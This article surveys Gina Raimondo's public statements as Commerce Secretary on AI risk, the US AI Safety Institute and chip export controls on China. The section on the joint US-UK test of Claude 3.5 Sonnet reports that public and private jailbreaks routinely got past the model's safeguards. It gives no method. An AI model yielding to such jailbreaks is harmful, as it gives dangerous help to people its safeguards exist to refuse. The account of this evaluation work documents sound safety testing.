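# Gina Raimondo's public statements on AI risk, AI safety and competition with China

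## Raimondo's role at Commerce and early statements on China, 2021 to October 2023

Gina Raimondo is an American politician and former venture capitalist who served as US Secretary of Commerce under President Joe Biden from March 2021 to January 2025. She was governor of Rhode Island for the six years before that. She grew up in Providence, where her father worked in the Bulova watch factory for 28 years until the company moved his job to China. She told that story in office when arguing that the United States had let too much of its industry go.

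The Commerce Department influences AI policy through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, the rules that forbid selling listed goods or technology abroad or require a government licence to do so. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. In September 2023 testimony, printed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Chips on the Table* (2024), Raimondo said the department had added more than 700 Chinese entries to that list since she took office.

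Another part of the department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develops ways to measure and test technology. It published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and the US AI Safety Institute became part of NIST later that year. The CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, gave Raimondo's department about $50 billion for semiconductors: $39 billion in incentives for manufacturers and $11 billion for research and training.

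Chips connect this to AI. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, takes thousands of processors working in parallel for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers using vast amounts of data. Older chips can do the same arithmetic, but a developer needs more of them, more electricity and more time, and at some point the training run becomes impractical. Advanced chips are also physical objects that very few factories can make, so a government can restrict them far more easily than ideas or software.

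The United States had its own weakness because American companies design the leading AI chips but factories in Taiwan make them. At an Atlantic Council event in 2022, Raimondo said the most advanced chip technology had to be in America. "It's not now. It's in Taiwan," she said. When a congressman asked in 2023 what would happen if China seized the island, she declined to discuss hypotheticals and said the only solution she could think of was to build American factories faster, because AI "consumes massive numbers of chips".

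### The 2021 remarks on Europe

Raimondo's early statements on China had little to do with AI. On 28 September 2021 she told CNBC that if the United States wanted to "slow down China's rate of innovation" it had to work with Europe. She was speaking ahead of the first meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, which opened in Pittsburgh the next day. According to PYMNTS, she gave commercial reasons, saying that China was taking American intellectual property, ignoring trade rules and breaking its agreements.

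The same day, she complained that Beijing was stopping Chinese airlines from buying tens of billions of dollars' worth of American aircraft, according to Michigan Public's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Calls For The U.S. To Counter China's Economic Power* (2021). So from the beginning she wanted to sell more to China while limiting what China could do with technology. The two aims can be compatible only if someone specifies which goods to sell and which to restrict, and in 2021 she had not yet done so. Slowing a country's "rate of innovation" is a broad goal that covers medicines and car batteries as much as weapons. Her later statements were narrower.

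### The October 2022 controls and the MIT speech

BIS introduced new controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them on 7 October 2022. Raimondo explained their purpose on 30 November in a speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the prepared text, *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo on the U.S. Competitiveness*, the controls covered chips that train large AI models and power China's advanced military and surveillance systems.

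They worked in two ways. Restrictions on sales kept the best foreign chips out of China, and restrictions on manufacturing equipment made it harder for Chinese factories to produce substitutes. The government also barred Americans from supporting the Chinese programmes in question. (The sales restrictions depended on technical limits, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon redesigned its products to fit under them.)

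Raimondo presented this as a change from earlier export controls, which she said had been reactive because Washington tried to contain Chinese capabilities after China had already obtained American intellectual property. The new controls were meant to act beforehand. She also set a goal of keeping "as large a lead as possible" in three families of technology: computing (including AI), biotechnology and clean energy. Ambrose (2022), in *Raimondo Spells Out Biden's Strategy for Competing with China*, traced the phrase to recent remarks by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser.

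Controls were only one part of the strategy. She began with investment at home, pointing out that the United States made 10 percent of the world's chips and none of the most advanced ones. The prepared text then covered defences against China, work with allies and finally trade with China, which she wanted to continue. That trade was worth more than $750 billion a year, and exports to China supported 750,000 American jobs. The department was running a programme to help small companies sell personal care products there. The South China Morning Post reported from the event that she ruled out seeking to decouple the two economies "in any way".

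The speech offered a loose test for which trade was welcome. Trade was fine if it did not threaten America's "core economic and national security interests or human rights values". This clearly rules out chips for military computers and allows shampoo, but the word "economic" leaves other cases open to dispute. A country that wants the largest possible lead in clean energy, for example, could call a good solar panel a threat to its core economic interests. A Chinese official reading the speech therefore had some reason to doubt that the controls were only about weapons and surveillance.

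The prepared text mentions AI only twice, in the list of technologies where America should lead and in the account of the October controls. Raimondo treated AI as a source of national power and did not discuss systems that malfunction, escape their developers' control or help criminals. Few politicians were discussing those risks when she gave the speech, on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Beijing, August 2023

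Raimondo travelled to China in late August 2023. Chinese officials asked her to loosen export controls, and she refused. She gave her fullest account of the refusal on 19 September, when she told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the United States did not negotiate or compromise on national security and would make no changes to the controls. Two weeks later she repeated the point in the Senate, where she called the trip "productive".

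The trip also covered ordinary commercial matters. Raimondo and her hosts set up a working group, which she described as "baby steps" in an interview (Schwartz, 2023, *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on her working group with China*). She wanted more business with China and pressed for equal treatment of American companies. She told the House committee that two Chinese payment firms, Alipay and UnionPay, could operate in the United States, while Visa and MasterCard could not do the same in China. She also complained that Chinese companies were testing self-driving cars on American roads while American companies had no such access in China.

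She put the distinction most clearly in the House hearing, where she said the United States did not want to hold back China's economy "per se", "but we do want to hold back their military". Mike Collins, the Georgia Republican who had asked about the trip, immediately disagreed, saying the economy should be held back too.

Raimondo's own argument raises a harder objection than Collins's. She justified strict controls by pointing to military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy under which, as she described it, the armed forces can go into any company and take its technology. If that is right, a Chinese buyer's promise that its chips are for online shopping gives little assurance, and Washington has to control the product whoever the customer is. That makes sense as security policy, but it also means the controls restrict Chinese civilian AI along with military AI, because both run on the same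 chips. Her line between the economy and the military works well for cosmetics or soybeans, but for AI it mostly describes her motive, and the economic harm is a side effect she was willing to accept.

### Huawei's phone and the missing tools

While Raimondo was in China, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei began selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro. Analysts believed that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the phone's main chip and had achieved a technical breakthrough to do so, according to *US has no evidence Huawei can make advanced smartphones in large volumes* (Shepardson, 2023). The chip was described as seven-nanometre, a label for a generation of manufacturing technology. Smaller numbers mean more circuitry in the same space. Factories in Taiwan had already reached three nanometres, but the October 2022 controls were supposed to keep China from reaching seven.

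Darrell Issa, a California Republican, told Raimondo at the House hearing that she had been "bushwhacked" and that the timing was deliberate. Lim (2023), in *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone 'incredibly disturbing'*, treated the timing as a coincidence. Raimondo did not address the timing. She said she was "upset" by the announcement, and that the only good news, if there was any, was the lack of evidence that China could make seven-nanometre chips "at scale".

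Scale was the right thing to ask about, because a manufacturer can sometimes make advanced chips with older equipment if it accepts high costs and many faulty chips. That may be workable for an expensive phone, but AI is harder to supply this way, since a single large training run can occupy thousands of processors, each much bigger than a phone chip. Her answer offered little reassurance, however, because she was reporting an absence of evidence about three weeks after the phone appeared, and it left open how soon SMIC might improve. The Washington Examiner's *'Upset' Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips 'at scale'* (2023) made a stronger claim in its headline than she had made in her testimony.

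By 4 October she sounded more worried. At a Senate hearing that day, she called the reports about Huawei "incredibly disturbing" (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *CHIPS and Science Implementation and Oversight*, 2025). Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, had asked what gaps in American export restrictions might have allowed a targeted company to make an advanced chip. "We need different tools," Raimondo answered. She backed the GUARD Act and the RESTRICT Act and asked for more money for enforcement.

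The bills did not really address Moran's point. Raimondo herself said they would strengthen the department's powers over information and communications technology, which she wanted to use against "connected apps". The Standard described the stalled proposal as a wider power over technology transactions that threaten national security. Such powers mainly cover risky foreign products and services inside the United States, whereas the problem with SMIC was that foreign equipment and know-how were reaching a factory in China. It is hard to see how a law about apps would have stopped the Huawei chip.

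Raimondo had told the House committee that BIS needed more enforcement agents and more technical experts, and she compared stopping Russia's evasion of export controls to whack-a-mole. To show that the department could be tough, she cited a $300 million fine on Seagate, an American company that had sold to Huawei in breach of the controls. The fine shows that BIS could punish a violation it had found, but she gave the senators no estimate of how many it was missing.

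Raimondo did not expect controls to win the competition, even with more agents. After the exchange with Issa, she told the House committee that what the country did "on offense", meaning investment in manufacturing and research, mattered much more than its defences. This was consistent with the order of priorities she had given at MIT ten months earlier.

### AI risk in the early statements

Very little of this testimony was about the dangers of AI itself. The House hearing lasted almost two and a half hours, and they came up in any detail only during the four minutes given to Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Lieu said he had just asked ChatGPT how to build a lethal virus and a dirty bomb, and it had refused both times. He worried about open models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can remove such safeguards fairly easily. He asked whether the department thought the larger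 open models needed regulation.

Raimondo said yes. She said AI had great promise, especially in medicine, but "the downside is just as scary". The White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, which she saw as a bridge until Congress passed regulations. She understood open models to be perhaps a generation behind the best closed ones, and therefore powerful enough to need their own rules, but she did not say what those rules should require. Neither she nor Lieu mentioned that open models are a problem for a policy based on restricting chips, because a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy the hardware to train a frontier model can still download one trained by someone else.

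Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, raised a concern about AI's effect on work. Raimondo replied that AI would change people's jobs and that the government had to make sure workers could retrain and were not left out.

In the Senate she came closer to linking safety with competition. She told John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, that NIST was now "kind of the lead agency" in the administration's work on AI, and that its standards should reflect democratic values in an AI "ecosystem" led by the United States. She told John Thune, a South Dakota Republican who wanted light regulation, that the country had to extend its lead in AI and balance the opportunity with guardrails. The guardrails she named, NIST's framework and the companies' commitments to the White House, were all voluntary.

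## The AI safety speeches, November 2023 to November 2024

Over the following year Raimondo gave AI safety much more attention. She made three main statements, tied to international meetings at Bletchley Park, Seoul and San Francisco, and set up a government body to test advanced models. The department published the Bletchley and San Francisco speeches as prepared texts and the Seoul statement as a press release. Journalists in San Francisco also quoted the speech as she delivered it, and their quotations differ from the prepared text in a few important places.

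### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Biden had signed an executive order on AI earlier that week. In the prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo named two dangers of the most advanced AI: people could misuse it, and the systems "may not operate as we intend". She gave no examples of either. Misuse would include a terrorist getting help from a model, which may be working exactly as designed. The second danger is that a model does something nobody asked for.

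Her policy combined voluntary measures with reporting. Leading companies had promised the White House that they would "red-team" their models (attack them to find weaknesses) and protect them from unauthorised release. Under the new order, Commerce would ask frontier developers to disclose their testing and security measures. Neither the promises nor the reporting gave the government power to stop a release, so a developer could report a bad result and still sell the model.

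In July, the linguist Emily Bender and the technology policy researcher Brandie Nonnecke had already told Tech Brew (2023) that they expected little from the companies' promises. Both thought the Federal Trade Commission, which had just opened an investigation into OpenAI, was a more effective regulator. Bender also regarded the fear of AI taking over as a "weird fantasy", so she would have objected to much of the summit's agenda as well as its methods.

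Raimondo's main announcement was the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which would help develop standards and provide places to test models for known and emerging risks. She also promised a consortium of outside organisations and a formal partnership with Britain's new institute.

She ended by citing the nuclear age, when the superpowers cooperated despite their rivalry. The comparison supports her view that countries can compete and still manage a shared danger. It is less useful for working out how, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot see everyone who copies a model's files. Raimondo acknowledged that AI was the more complex problem because it involved every nation as well as private companies. She said safety would require "the commitment of every country".

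### Elections, bioterrorism and the agreement with Britain

The consortium started work on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. At the launch, a reporter asked about a robocall that had imitated Biden's voice, and Raimondo said she was "very worried" about AI disrupting elections (Chalfant, 2024, *US commerce secretary is 'very worried' about AI being used to disrupt elections*). People often asked her whether AI would "eliminate the human race", but she was calmer about that, saying that humans were in charge and that these were the "early innings" (Barr, 2024, *Commerce Secretary 'very worried' about AI being used nefariously in 2024 election*).

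On 1 April she and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed the partnership promised at Bletchley. In her prepared text, *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she argued for working across borders because unsafe AI developed in one country could endanger all the others. The two institutes would share research and keep their tests aligned as far as possible. According to Reuters' *US, Britain announce partnership on AI safety, testing* (2024), they planned at least one joint test on a publicly available model.

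In an interview with Reuters that day, Raimondo said she was particularly concerned about bioterrorism and "a nuclear war simulation", where the consequences could be catastrophic and the government needed "zero tolerance". That standard was demanding for the institute, which had no power to forbid anything. But she was hiring people who took catastrophic risks seriously, and later that month she made Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on keeping advanced AI under human control, the institute's head of AI safety. The department announced his appointment in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

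### The Seoul statement, May 2024

Raimondo issued the Seoul statement on 21 May as the second summit began. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, took part in the summit. TIME interviewed Raimondo in her Washington office that day for a profile, *How U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is navigating America's AI future*, in which Henshall (2024) wrote that Biden had given her responsibility for both access to advanced chips and the safety of AI systems. OpenAI had shown her GPT-4 in February 2023, before its release, and she used it to write a speech that came out "alarmingly close" to her own prose.

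Henshall also found that her business-friendly approach made her popular with the heads of the companies she was supposed to steer. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, was one of her many industry advisers. These relationships matter because the institute has no legal powers and needs companies to cooperate. They also give the institute a reason to avoid offending those companies.

"Safety fosters innovation," Raimondo said in the department's statement, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The accompanying strategy rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute would advance that science, spread good practice and support other organisations doing the same work. At the time, there were no standard ways to measure frontier models, and methods for testing them were still underdeveloped.

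The statement also announced a network of government testing bodies. At Bletchley, Raimondo had appealed to every country, but now she wanted "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules for AI. That week, in NPR's *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act" on AI* (2024), Ari Shapiro pointed out that China exports AI around the world and was outside the network. Raimondo agreed that there was "work to do with China". She said she could imagine a common standard for AI in nuclear weapons or bioterrorism, since no country wanted a disaster involving either.

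Shapiro then asked whether the institute could stop a company from doing something harmful. "Ultimately, Congress needs to act," Raimondo replied. She said her department could work on the science and set standards, but fines or criminal penalties needed legislation.

Her answer was frank, but earlier in the interview she had overpromised by saying the government would test "all of the most sophisticated models" before release. Three months later, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced NIST's first testing agreements with developers, which gave the institute access to major new models from two companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI did not join until May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The first agreements were also not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and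 Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

### The first joint test

The American and British institutes published their first joint pre-deployment test on 19 November 2024. They had examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and given the company their findings before the release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the safeguards meant to make it refuse harmful requests. The testers compared the model with the previous Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

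In biology, only the American institute published results. The model scored well below human experts on most multiple-choice questions about research tasks, and about the same as the other models. When the testers gave it access to specialist biology software, it did better and sometimes beat the experts. This suggests that testing a model without such tools can understate what a user could do with it.

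The hacking results showed little change. The model solved 13 of the American institute's 40 public challenges (32.5 percent), one fewer than the best comparison model. It solved 36 percent of the British institute's apprentice-level tasks, against 29 percent for the best comparison model.

The gains were clearer in AI development. The American institute asked the model to improve other machine-learning models and scored it on a scale where 100 percent meant matching the best human improvement. The model averaged 57 percent, compared with 48 percent for the next-best model. In the British tests, it scored only slightly higher on software engineering (66 percent against 64) but much higher on general reasoning (47 against 35).

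Its safeguards performed badly. A jailbreak is a request worded to get a forbidden answer out of a model. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them worked. The British testers added private ones and could routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other models had the same weakness. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, saw "significant shortcomings" in the biology and safeguard results and took them as evidence that the institute's work was important.

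NIST called the findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources, and cautioned that the safeguard results could not by themselves determine the model's risks. The institutes compared the model with its rivals, but the published summary gives no level of ability at which they would have called it too dangerous to release.

### The San Francisco speech, November 2024

Raimondo spoke the next day, 20 November, at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier and had promised to repeal Biden's executive order. The network's ten members were the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. According to TIME, it aimed to build a common technical understanding of AI risks and chose three priorities: synthetic content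 such as deepfakes, testing general-purpose models, and assessing the risks of advanced systems.

The network had also run a small trial, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. NIST explained that they knowingly used some benchmarks that were probably too easy, because they wanted to learn how to run a test together.

The prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, is the gravest of the three statements. In it, Raimondo said that AI could "replace the human mind" and that some experts feared it might "go off the rails and lead to our extinction". She said that parents feared deepfakes of their children and security officials feared bioterrorism. She also warned against letting ambition make people "sleepwalk into our own undoing".

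This was a marked change from February, when she had answered the extinction question by saying that humans were in control. Even so, she attributed the fear to "some experts" and did not say how likely she thought extinction was. Her answer to it had hardly changed. "We have a choice," she said in San Francisco, because people were the ones developing the technology. That is a good reply to someone who thinks disaster is inevitable, but it does little to address the worry that developers will lose control of a system they chose to build.

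Unemployment was the larger addition. In 2023 she had told Congress that government must help workers retrain. In the San Francisco text, she treated talk of retraining as inadequate and called for restructuring education across a whole career and developing AI at a pace that lets people adjust. She compared the danger to what happened with supply chains, where companies pursued efficiency and profit while workers lost their jobs and communities crumbled. By her description, the institute was concentrating on risks to national security and public safety, so none of its tests could show whether a model would put people out of work.

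The speech as reported was softer in places than the prepared text. According to TIME, Raimondo said that "advancing AI is the right thing to do", but that advancing it as fast as possible without thinking about the consequences was not. The prepared passage contains only the criticism. TIME quoted her line about replacing the human mind, but the extinction sentence does not appear in its report, in Euronews' *AI experts and officials gather to discuss safety amid Trump administration uncertainty* (2024) or in the San Francisco Chronicle's report, so it is safest to attribute it to the prepared text. She also said more about politics than she had planned, telling the audience that dangerous AI was in no party's interest.

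### Certification without a certifier

The strongest policy statement in the prepared text is that "if we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released". It follows a sentence about what governments need to know, so "we" most naturally means governments. The San Francisco Chronicle reported the line as "if you can't certify", according to Government Technology's *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration*. "You" may just mean anyone, but it could also mean that the companies in the room would do the certifying.

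Either version puts the burden of proof on those who want to release a model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed a law that would do the same by requiring licences for the most advanced systems and making developers show that a system is suitable for release. Raimondo did not propose licensing. In the same speech she said the AI Safety Institute was "not a regulator", and the only testing she could cite was voluntary.

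The Claude test shows how far the government was from her standard. Anthropic had been selling the model for four weeks when she spoke, and the institutes had neither certified it nor claimed they could. If she meant the sentence literally, she was condemning that release and every other frontier release of the period. The sentence makes more sense as a goal for when the science improves, and she did say the science was not yet where it needed to be. But such a goal gives a developer no guidance about a model it wants to release next month.

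There were reasons to keep the institute out of regulation. Kelly argued in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* that frontier models were so new and changed so quickly that her staff had to adapt quickly and concentrate on research. Companies may also be more open with scientists than with an agency that can fine them. But another body would still have to regulate to keep uncertified models off the market.

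Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies taking part, told the San Francisco meeting that "we absolutely have to make testing mandatory", though he urged care in how the government did it. Raimondo's answer to this criticism was still the one she had given NPR, that penalties were up to Congress.

Congress did not provide them. One bill would have authorised the institute to develop standards, and another would have created a certification system. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, later described Senator Ted Cruz as opposed to all such measures. A former senior official of the institute said in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that Congress had never authorised it. The institute therefore depended on the administration that had created it, and the next administration renamed it.

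### Does safety help innovation?

Raimondo argued that safety work would speed up the industry, not slow it down as some people feared. She had asserted this in May without explaining why. In San Francisco she explained, in remarks quoted by TIME, that safety breeds trust, trust speeds adoption, and adoption leads to more innovation, in a "virtuous cycle". Her prepared text also includes the claim that safety work avoids the risk of "overly burdensome regulation".

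Safety can build trust only if people hear about it and like what they hear. The Claude test showed the public that a leading model's safeguards were easy to get around, which is not reassuring. Such testing may still earn trust over time if developers fix the problems it exposes, but only if the testers keep publishing. By November 2026 the institute's successor had stopped publishing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

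The evidence that trust speeds adoption is mixed. In a December 2023 survey by the Bipartisan Policy Center and Morning Consult, cited in a document published by the Senate Commerce Committee, 52 percent of small businesses saw issues like data privacy as a barrier to using AI, and 50 percent named uncertainty over regulation. So trust seems to matter to customers. But a shop owner worried about customer records learns nothing from a test of whether a model can help with biology. ChatGPT had also become very popular before the institute existed. Government testing probably matters more to hospitals and banks, which are accountable for a system's mistakes.

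Adoption should lead to innovation, since customers bring in money and show developers where products fail. But this argument conflicts with the rest of the speech, in which Raimondo wanted AI to develop at a pace that gave workers time to adjust. A faster cycle of adoption and innovation would address companies' worry about growth but give workers less time.

The claim about regulation has some circumstantial support. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements amid a push for regulation that included a controversial California bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, then vetoed the bill, which would have required some testing of the largest models. The timing does not show that the agreements influenced him. SecurityWeek reported that industry groups were mostly pleased with the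 department's voluntary standards and wanted Congress to write the institute's work into law. Craig Albright, a lobbyist for a software trade group that included OpenAI, also said in ABC News' *The outlook is uncertain for AI regulations* that national laws would help markets develop.

Even if every step of Raimondo's argument holds, a firm that delays a model to fix a fault bears the cost alone, while the whole industry gains from the public's trust in AI. A less careful competitor can benefit from that trust and release its model first. Her argument therefore supports a rule that binds every developer better than it supports the voluntary system she was defending.

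### The objection from Cruz

Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, criticised the administration from the opposite direction. In a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland dated 21 November, the day after the San Francisco speech, he asked whether a British nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The Centre was about to host a separate conference in San Francisco with the British institute. Cruz also argued that the administration was importing European regulation, that its concern about misinformation would lead to censorship, and that tying American policy to foreign agendas would put the country behind China.

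Parts of this were weak. Cruz called the British institute a regulator, although its work with the Americans was research and voluntary tests. He described the supposed risks of AI as disinformation, bias and environmental harm, but the joint test had dealt with biology and hacking. NIST's guidance did cover misinformation, though, and it was the first risk Raimondo mentioned when NPR asked her for an example. Cruz's complaint about Congress was stronger. The administration had made the agreement with Britain without explicit direction from Congress and, he said, had not given Congress a copy.

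Other Republicans were friendlier. Todd Young of Indiana sent the San Francisco meeting a recorded message calling global collaboration "essential", and Mike Rounds of South Dakota praised NIST's technical services in Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*.

Raimondo had addressed most of Cruz's general argument the day before he signed the letter, when she said that the institute was not a regulator, that it did not want to stifle innovation and that safety was not a partisan cause. She had also told TIME in September that the best protection for national security was for the United States always to keep its lead over China, an aim Cruz shared (TIME's *Gina Raimondo* (2024)). The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging* had already asked how this aim fitted with her rejection of Silicon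 Valley's "move fast and break things" attitude, since staying ahead requires continued development. Her claim that safety speeds innovation was meant to remove the conflict, but it does not settle what to do if a Chinese rival is about to catch up with an American model that a test has shown to be dangerous.

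## Statements in office on AI chips and China, December 2023 to January 2025

On 2 December 2023, Raimondo spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, an annual meeting of military commanders, members of Congress and defence companies. A month earlier, at Bletchley Park, she had asked every country to help make AI safe. Now she told the forum, "We're a couple of years ahead of China," and "no way are we gonna let them catch up." She said AI chips in the wrong hands were "as deadly as any weapon", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023). A longer excerpt in The Washington Times (2023) shows that she had just praised American semiconductor design, so she probably meant a lead in chips and not in AI models.

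She also asked for money for BIS, whose budget of about $200 million, "the cost of a few fighter jets", was no more than it had received ten years earlier. The day before, she had told Politico (2023) that licence requests had doubled over the same period. She wanted to rely less on listing individual companies, which can reappear under other names, and more on denying a whole class of technology to a country. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, agreed that BIS should be stronger but added that "actions speak louder than words".

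Raimondo's Reagan and Bletchley speeches are compatible in principle, as she had implied at Bletchley with her comparison to the nuclear age. At the Reagan forum she still wanted to talk to China, saying that without communication the two countries would move faster towards escalation.

Getting China to cooperate on safety is difficult because a government told it must stay behind has reason to suspect that a proposed safety rule is another way to keep it there. In her reported remarks, Raimondo treated the American lead as something to preserve and did not suggest using any of it to be more cautious. She could have argued that a two-year lead gives American developers time to test their models properly, which would have made the chip controls part of the safety policy.

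### How Nvidia stayed under the threshold

Raimondo singled out Nvidia. She said that if a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line that enables them to do AI", she would control it "the very next day" (Martin, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, 2023). The cut line is the performance threshold above which a chip needs an export licence. Nvidia had already designed two chips to stay below it and was preparing three more.

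The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could perform 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). BIS multiplies operations by the number of bits to compare chips that use different number formats. The first condition therefore becomes a score of 300 × 16 = 4,800, which BIS now calls total processing performance in its rules.

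Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion of these operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its connections run at 600 gigabytes per second. It therefore needed a licence. For Chinese customers, Nvidia produced the A800, which had the same processing power but connections of 400 gigabytes per second. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, the slower connections were enough to let Nvidia sell the A800 without a licence. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the newer H100, which scores about 15,800.

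Slower connections handicap training because thousands of chips have to keep sharing their results, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by removing connection speed as a condition, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explained. A score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence, and both the A800 and the H800 exceeded it. BIS also wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips, so it added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* set out the new limits:

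- A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more.
- Some weaker data-centre chips fell into a "gray zone", where an exporter could notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection. These were chips scoring from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips scoring at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below 2,400. A density of 3.2 would still have put it in the gray zone, but spreading modest performance over a large piece of silicon lowers a chip's density. EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB* lists an area of 814 square millimetres for a chip of the same generation. If the H20 uses the same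 silicon, its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, and Nvidia could sell it without even notifying BIS.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (GB/s) | Sale to China under the 2022 rule | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
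| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's processing power, which makes it a poor chip for training. But the speed of running a finished model often depends on how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory, which neither rule measured. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, found the H20 more than 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models.

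The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worked more slowly than Raimondo's promise to act "the very next day" suggested. It had taken about eleven months to restrict the A800, and the H20 remained legal for the rest of her term, leaving the Trump administration to decide what to do about it. In October she had promised reporters updates "at least annually", which was more realistic. BIS knew that delay was harmful. When companies asked for longer notice of new rules, it replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that six months' warning would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

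The National Interest objected that a threshold defines what companies may sell, so Nvidia had designed the H20 in good faith. Raimondo answered that industry should follow the government's purpose as well as its numbers. "We just draw the line, and they engineer around the line," she said, according to Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*. She wanted continuous discussions with companies, and chips with "no AI special sauce". She was right that a fixed number encourages companies to design around it. But a company cannot test a design against the government's intention, and "no AI special sauce", taken literally, would have ended all sales of AI chips to China.

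### What Nvidia could sell

She corrected that impression nine days later, on 11 December, when she told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China" because most of them would have commercial uses. She said it could not ship the most powerful chips, "which would enable China to train their frontier models" (Cyprus Mail's *US in talks with Nvidia about AI chip sales to China* (2023)). The same day she called Nvidia "a good partner" but said her department examined "every spec of every new chip", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Looking Into Nvidia's AI Chips for China, Raimondo Says* (2023).

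This distinction was more practical than the one she had drawn in September between China's economy and its military, because BIS can at least measure a chip's performance. But it is still a distinction of degree, since by the scores in the table about seven H20s do as much arithmetic as one H100. The threshold therefore makes training a frontier model harder and more expensive, but not impossible.

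The controls also cost American companies sales. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of China's $7 billion market for AI chips. Robert Atkinson, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Export Compliance Daily that American firms would lose the most profitable part of their market and have less to spend on the next generation of chips.

At the Reagan forum, Raimondo told chip executives who were "a little cranky" about lost revenue that "such is life". But she accepted part of Atkinson's argument, saying that controls could go too far and deny companies money they needed to innovate. She kept pressing allies to adopt matching rules because the loss was worse if China could buy the same goods from Japan, Germany or the Netherlands. The fear proved exaggerated for Nvidia, at least, whose total revenue more than doubled in the financial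 year ending in January 2025 because of strong demand elsewhere.

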